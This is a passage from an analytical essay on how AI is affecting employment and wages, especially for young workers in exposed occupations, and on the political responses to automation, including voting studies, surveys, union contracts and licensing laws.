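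AI research is at the other extreme, where both pay and spending on AI are very high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, valued at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the value of this use has been growing very quickly.

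A worker on $30 an hour costs $240 for an eight-hour day, so $2,400 of AI is ten times what an employer could save by replacing that worker completely. OpenAI must therefore value the extra research as well as the hours saved. It also makes the AI, so its real cost is probably below the list price. Few other employers can be in this position, but the example suggests one way AI could spread first through well-paid work even if nobody is trying to cut the wage bill.

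### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence on employment, using records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores and compared employment before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

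Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

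Employers made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Layoffs would have made departures more common. Total employment in the sample still rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, because workers under 26 are less than a tenth of the total.

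Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. In occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over, employment growth was about 10% lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than 1% lower for workers over 40. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people worked with Claude more.

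These comparisons do not prove that AI caused the decline, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of those differences.

| Allowing for | Gap at ages 22–25, firms followed since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap at ages 22–25, firms followed since 2021 (percentage points) |
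|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 (no clear effect) |
| All three | −8.0 (no clear effect) | −5.1 (no clear effect) |

Adjusting for education shrinks the estimates far more than any other adjustment, and this is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But if AI is best at knowledge learned from textbooks, adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI. In occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs also shrank while the least exposed grew, which is some evidence that poorly prepared graduates are not the whole explanation.

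### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, cites two studies that find hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two dates, so AI can't have caused the initial fall.

Interest rates are less likely to explain the whole decline. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, and controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changes it. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office employers. SIEPR adds that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues included further controls, the decline in entry-level jobs became notable only in 2024. By then, AI was more capable and more widely used.

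Some of the decline reversed an earlier boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. That leaves it about 17 points below its relative level before the pandemic, a drop that over-hiring during the pandemic can't easily explain.

ADP's customers may also be unusual. Its payroll data showed a gap of 13.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, while a national census survey covering 2022 to 2024, a comparable period, showed a gap of only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. SIEPR also finds no sign of a wider problem in unemployment rates, which have risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

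Counts of missing jobs are larger but even harder to attribute to AI. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main estimate is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

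The size of that gap depends on which earlier trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, extended the growth of 2015–19 instead and put the gap at about 3 million jobs. Neither figure measures the effect of AI. The report has more specific evidence from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it had barely changed.

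Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while their employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak. AI could explain this, but so could firms realizing that they had hired too many people.

### Denmark's linked records

Studies that compare occupations cannot show whether the employers who cut hiring are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, lawyers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and did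 the same for workplaces.

By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young workers' jobs any more than others did. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it is not decisive, because the comparison can't detect anything that affects both groups of workplaces equally. About 41% of workers used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, and a firm without chatbots may still lose customers to one that has them. The data also end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own and before much of the American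 gap opened.

In census surveys cited by SIEPR, only 5% of American firms say that AI has changed their employment so far, with as many reporting gains as losses. In another study SIEPR cites, firms that adopted AI grew their workforce by 10% over the next two years, although growing firms may be more likely to adopt it.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in exposed jobs, especially since 2024. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimates in the table alone range from 5 to 19 percentage points, and the national data suggest that the payroll figures may be too high.

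### High-paying occupations, low-paid beginners

On most measures, better-paid occupations are more exposed to AI. Within exposed occupations, however, beginners have fared worse than their experienced colleagues, who usually earn more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI replaced the most expensive workers first.

One explanation is that AI is better at beginners' work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models can replace written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, but that pattern disappears once they control for education. A call-centre study described by SIEPR fits this explanation. An AI assistant helped novices and less skilled agents resolve 30% more issues an hour, while highly skilled agents gained nothing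 and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

Supervision may be another reason. Suppose a junior worker on $30 an hour does the two-hour task and nobody normally checks the work, so the task costs $60. AI attempts it for $10, but a senior colleague on $90 an hour has to spend 0.4 hours checking the result, which costs $36, and redoing the failures costs another $18. The total with AI is $64, so the employer saves $4 by using the junior.

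If the senior already checks everything the junior does, the task costs $96 by hand. With AI it costs $64, plus about $11 for checking the redone work, so the employer saves $21. AI fits easily into junior jobs because employers already pay someone to check the work. The senior's wage counts against AI here. Hémous and colleagues similarly found that expensive skilled labour discourages automation.

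Employment by age also does not show whose tasks AI has taken over. A senior programmer who saves ten hours a week with AI can use them for work that a new recruit would have done. The firm saves its most expensive hours, but it cuts staff by leaving a junior post empty because that is easier than dismissing someone. High pay could therefore be encouraging firms to use AI even though the people who lose out are poorly paid.

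### What has happened to pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, among either young or older workers. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are largest in highly paid occupations.

New graduates appear to have done worse. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that, for graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings were 13% lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. These findings are compatible with steady pay in exposed jobs, because wage figures for those jobs don't include graduates who failed to get one.

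Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, disagree more directly in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate a fall of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and found no significant effect among top earners.

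Their estimate for service workers, a fall of 24.3%, is hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. Few service occupations score highly for Claude use, so a few unusual ones may explain the result. If the broader pattern is right, employers have used AI to hold down wages that were already low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high wages speed the use of AI.

### Do the historical explanations carry over?

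None of these studies isolates the effect of wages. Researchers studying farm machinery could compare the same work in places that lost many men and places that lost few. Studies of AI mostly compare different occupations, so they can't separate the effect of high pay from that of education, desk work or other things that accompany it. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) comes closer by rating the same tasks separately for each country and counting a task as exposed only if the technology can do it cost-effectively. However, it estimates where automation would be worthwhile and doesn't measure whether employers have adopted it.

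The Danish survey suggests that wages had little to do with who adopted chatbots. Productive firms tend to pay more, and a firm with twice the productivity was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use. But all firm characteristics together explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement between employers in the same occupation. The cost formula predicts this weak link when a tool is almost free. Adoption of agents that cost $40 a task should depend more on wages.

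Forecasters also disagree about which end of the pay scale will lose more jobs. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more than 70% of the employment in declining occupations to be in the two lowest-paid fifths, mainly in office support, sales and transport. Their forecast covers every kind of automation and other economic trends, so it can differ from measures of language-model exposure without contradicting them.

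Ease of checking seems to matter more for AI than it did for the hand trades, where nearly all the work was easy to check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is taking over checkable, routine tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. In Denmark, 35% of the new AI-related work that people described was checking quality or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers now spend time detecting homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them extra work. But these studies did not measure checking time across occupations, so the link between ease of checking and employment is still a guess. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing code, which people can test by running it, so a task that is easy to check can still be hard for the model.

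Wage premiums have so far been a poor guide to who loses work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts that employers will focus automation on workers who earn well above their next best option. Freelancers seldom earn much of a premium, but they were among the first to lose work, and an employer can drop them by not offering another job. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites a study of a large online platform where advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. More than half of the firms that had hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025.

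Premiums may be disappearing less visibly, through firms keeping their existing staff but no longer recruiting. Current workers would then keep their premiums, but young people would lose the chance to earn them. That loss would partly explain the lower earnings of graduates who moved into worse-paying industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at wages over 36 years, long enough for employers to replace most of their staff, while the studies of AI cover less than four years.

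Licensing could slow AI as guild rules slowed the ribbon loom, but the evidence is thin. Only about 6% of Danish workers in the survey said their employer banned chatbots. Some of the remaining bans were in financial advice, where data are confidential, and in law, where mistakes are costly, so professional rules may have had little to do with them. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, most clearly into IT support and office work, which do not require formal credentials. This suggests that credentials keep newcomers out even when AI could help them do the work. Licensing may therefore protect the people already in a job without keeping AI out of it. McKinsey expects about 85% of growing jobs to require a credential or certification.

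Labour shortages led English farms to adopt threshing machines, but American employers now use language models most in work where young recruits are plentiful. Levanon (2026) describes a shortage of blue-collar workers alongside high unemployment among young graduates. This is consistent with the farm evidence, because a firm that can't find electricians has a strong reason to automate their work, but a language model can't wire a house. A proper test would compare places that suddenly lost office workers with places that didn't, for example after a cut in visas for foreign programmers.

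## The political response to job loss from robots and AI

Few croppers or handloom weavers could vote, so they petitioned, went to court or broke machines. Workers in the same position today can vote for a party that promises to help them. The best evidence on whether they do concerns industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble in factories, because they have been replacing workers through several elections.

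### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether Donald Trump gained more votes where employers had added more robots. They had robot numbers by industry but not by place, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries its people worked in:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs in 2011 × robots added per thousand workers nationally, 2011–15)

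Suppose a tenth of an area's workers make cars, carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry added any. The area's exposure is 0.1 × 20, or 2. Frey and colleagues compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. The last column, calculated from those estimates, compares a county a quarter of the way up the range of exposure with one three-quarters of the way up.

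| Allowing for | Republican gain per unit of exposure | Gap between the two counties |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Local unemployment, population and demographics | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Also manufacturing, Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Also differences between states | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The third row is the paper's main attempt to separate the effect of robots from that of trade. Adding Chinese imports and offshoring barely changes the estimate, probably because robots and imports mostly affected different places. The paper accounts for immigration less fully, since it includes the share of residents born abroad but not how voters felt about immigrants. Trump hardly mentioned technology in his campaign, and someone who lost a job to a robot could easily have blamed foreign competition.

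Robots might also have gone to areas that were turning Republican for other reasons. To address this, Frey and colleagues recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the election. The estimate with all controls rises to 1.3 points. But this version still uses American robot numbers, so the result could reflect some other trouble in the American industries that bought robots. A second version uses robot adoption in ten European countries, which would address that problem, but its estimate with all controls is too imprecise to be useful, at 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9.

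Their best-known result is that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot exposure had hardly grown. This depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins by 0.01 of a percentage point in their calculation. With the table's estimate of 0.5 instead of 1.3, only Michigan switches to Clinton and Trump still wins. The calculation also assumes that fewer robots would have changed nothing else about the election. Robots probably added to Trump's vote in exposed counties, but the evidence that they decided the election is much weaker.

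### The radical right in western Europe

A county that swings to the right may contain many people whom robots never affected. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore examines individual voters in western Europe. It could not rely on each person's current job to measure exposure to robots, because automation may already have changed that job. For example, a former welder who now drives a van would look safe from factory robots.

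They instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. They combined those probabilities with a score for how easily each job could be automated and the pace of robot adoption in that country and year. For example, someone who would have had a 60% chance of holding a job scoring 0.8 and a 40% chance of holding one scoring 0.2 has an average score of 0.56. The political effect should be greater if robots are spreading quickly.

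People with higher exposure to robots were more likely to support the radical right. The link remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for globalization, hostility to immigrants, traditional values and the feeling of losing status. Losing work to a robot may make people feel they are losing status, so controlling for that feeling could hide part of the effect. But the study's estimates of people's jobs depend on personal characteristics, which can influence votes for reasons unrelated to robots.

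Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from automation and from globalization tend to vote in similar ways. One important difference, he said, is that firms buying robots are usually successful and produce income that governments could redistribute. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction went to the right, but the team was still collecting the data to test this, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*.

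### Threatened workers with degrees or good pay

Most of the people robots displaced lacked degrees. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used a survey of 23,420 people in 27 countries to see whether graduates react the same way. The survey ended just before ChatGPT was released, but about a third of those with higher education, and about a third of those without, already thought a machine or program was likely to take their job within five years.

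Higher-educated people who felt replaceable were about 3 percentage points more likely than other higher-educated people to support a populist right-wing party, similar to the effects earlier studies found among less educated workers. They were also about 2 points less likely to support left-wing parties, though this difference could be due to chance. The survey asked people only once, so a generally pessimistic outlook might explain both their fear of being replaced and their party preference.

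Knotz also found that among people who had not completed upper secondary school and felt replaceable, support for the populist right rose with household income, reaching around 30% in the higher income groups. Many people in those groups may have been earning a wage premium, as the croppers were.

Views on economic policy explain little of the shift toward the populist right. Graduates who felt replaceable wanted more compensation, such as unemployment benefits, and less spending on training. But people who want more compensation are usually less likely to support the populist right, so this preference should have moved these graduates away from it. Knotz thinks authoritarian reactions to a threat may matter more, although the survey could not measure them.

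A newer survey that asked specifically about AI did not find the same link with voting. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI company where he works. People who expected AI to replace their job were not clearly more likely to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Jacobs did not report this separately for graduates, so the two results may be compatible.

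Expecting to lose a job to AI does not always make people hostile to it. Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their job. Among those who expected to be replaced, about half of those who mainly valued purpose, company or status thought AI would make more work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for money. People who expected AI to damage their whole industry were much more negative about AI's political effects, and in Britain they were also more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged". A threat to a whole industry therefore seems to affect people's politics more than a threat to their own job.

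### What people want governments to do

Most people want some government action on AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read any political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. In Britain, seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects and one in five expect AI to cause civil unrest, according to *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026).

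Seeing what AI can do affects which policies people want. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched a language model perform the most frequent core task in their occupation. Afterwards they were more supportive of regulating AI and taxing automation, but no more supportive of ordinary redistribution. The Yorkshire croppers also wanted limits on machinery.

An earlier British experiment had a different result. In mid-2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age adults use generative AI. Those people did not feel more at risk than the rest and liked the technology better, yet they gave more support to progressive social policy. Concern about other people may explain this. The researchers also accept that self-interest could become more important as AI spreads, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does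 AI change what people expect from government?*

High earners are more hopeful than low earners about how AI will affect their own jobs. In an American poll reported in Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. The liberal group Groundwork Collaborative commissioned the poll with the polling firm Ipsos. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) adds that about half of the higher earners used AI at work at least a few times a month. Across all incomes, 51% of workers thought AI's benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% thought workers would benefit most.

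Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI rose with income and education but did not differ significantly by occupation. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs were less inclined than others to put safety ahead of innovation, and more strongly preferred government control to company control. The survey covered policing and war as well as work, so its results do not show that high earners want laws to protect jobs.

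Money might not fully compensate people who lose their work. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their job. One in five said they would refuse even 120% of their salary, including 22% of high earners and 21% of low earners. People might respond differently to a real offer, but these answers suggest that income support alone would leave some opposition at every level of pay.

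### What politicians say about AI and work

Politicians rarely propose the compensation that many threatened workers say they want. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work, and its relevance labels matched a human coder's in 98% of a test sample. Only 5,317 speeches, or 0.35%, were about AI and work, though the subject came up more often over time. The table shows the responses speakers proposed.

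| Response | Share of responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI and invest in it | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, robot taxes |
| Train people | 20.6% | Retraining, AI literacy |
| Compensate people | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work described it as a threat. Radical-right politicians mostly described it as an opportunity, much as conservatives and liberals did. Voters exposed to robots had moved towards the radical right, but its politicians have not made AI's threat to jobs one of their main causes. They may see more to gain from talking about national strength and immigration.

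Political campaigning may also have less effect than the polls suggest. Battiston and colleagues gave some people a fictional politician's statement about AI. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic or balanced one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Overall, about 43% of people said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but only about 3% did.

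### Contracts that limit the savings from AI

Some unions have won limits on machines through contracts rather than laws. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a contract that lets studios use AI but not treat its output as the work of a writer. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot require them to use an AI program.

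The contract also reduces what a studio can save by using AI. Suppose an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the contract, a studio could generate a poor script with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000 by paying only for the rewrite. Under the contract, the AI draft does not count as an earlier writer's script, so the studio has to pay the writer $100,000 as the first author. But the contract cannot stop a studio from commissioning fewer scripts, and it does not cover producers who have no agreement with the union.

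Film and television actors went on strike in 2023 and won rules requiring consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Video-game performers began a strike over similar protections in July 2024 and approved a new contract a year later.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have stronger protection. They struck for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they approved a six-year contract that raises base pay from $39 to $63 an hour. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and requires employers to agree on staffing with the union before they introduce partly automated equipment.

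One contract covers the major ports from Maine to Texas, so those ports cannot take trade from each other by automating first. The ribbon makers wanted an Empire-wide ban for the same reason. West Coast ports have a different union, which gave employers the right to automate in 2008, so some competition remains. The pay rise also increases by about 60% what employers would save by replacing a dockworker with a machine, so if the ban ever ends, they will have a stronger reason to automate than they had in 2024.

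### Licences and proposed laws

Many professionals have the kind of legal protection that guild masters once had. State licensing can reserve a task for qualified people even if a machine could do it. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, while letting licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The law's supporters spoke mainly about protecting patients, but it also protects therapists' jobs.

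A licence, like a guild's privilege, protects workers only as long as the government supports it. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor. Patients who cannot find or afford a doctor may well want the government to relax licensing rules.

American proposals aimed directly at job loss have been more modest than the dockworkers' contract. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced that November would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the federal government. Such reports would help measure displacement but not prevent it, and they would not count jobs lost when employers stop hiring.

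Senator Bernie Sanders has suggested going further. As Chueri and Törnberg note, his October 2025 report warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. It proposed a 32-hour week and a tax on robots. By the break-even rule, a tax of 12s a week on the machine in the earlier example would raise its break-even wage from 17s to 20s. Language models are harder to tax this way because one model serves millions of people and a government would have to decide which uses replace a worker.

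### Will professionals delay AI for longer?

Unlike the croppers, professionals can vote and have money for campaigns, and many belong to associations that help set the rules of their occupation. A third of graduates felt replaceable even before ChatGPT, and Knotz's results suggest that feeling this way can change their politics. If lawyers, accountants and programmers all came to see AI as a threat, they would be much more powerful than 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers.

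They may not come to see it that way, because many of them benefit from AI. A lawyer who uses AI to finish a contract in half the time may fear for the profession and still want to keep using it. A cropper gained nothing from a shearing frame unless he owned one. In the Groundwork poll, the higher earners were the most hopeful about AI. Knotz also cites earlier research in which graduates who gained from digital technology tended to support mainstream parties.

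In the United States, the clearest harm so far has been to young people whom employers did not hire. Jacobs found that younger workers felt more at risk from AI than older ones. But people who have never entered a profession cannot strike, and they have little say in its association. Older workers already in the profession could protect themselves by tightening entry requirements while continuing to use AI, which would make things worse for beginners.

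Workers in many exposed occupations also lack the means to act together. Programmers and market researchers work for thousands of separate employers, usually without a licence or a union. If one firm's staff refused to use AI, its customers could go to another firm. The writers and dockworkers already had unions and could stop an entire industry. A petition is a poor substitute for that power when 43% of people say they support it but only 3% sign.

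Long delays therefore seem likely mainly in work that the law reserves for licensed people, and in industries where one union contract covers most competitors. High pay helps workers fund a campaign against automation, but it creates neither condition. In most other office work, professionals will probably not hold AI back for long as long as it helps those already employed. That could change if employers began dismissing experienced staff in large numbers, because those workers have the money and influence in their professions.
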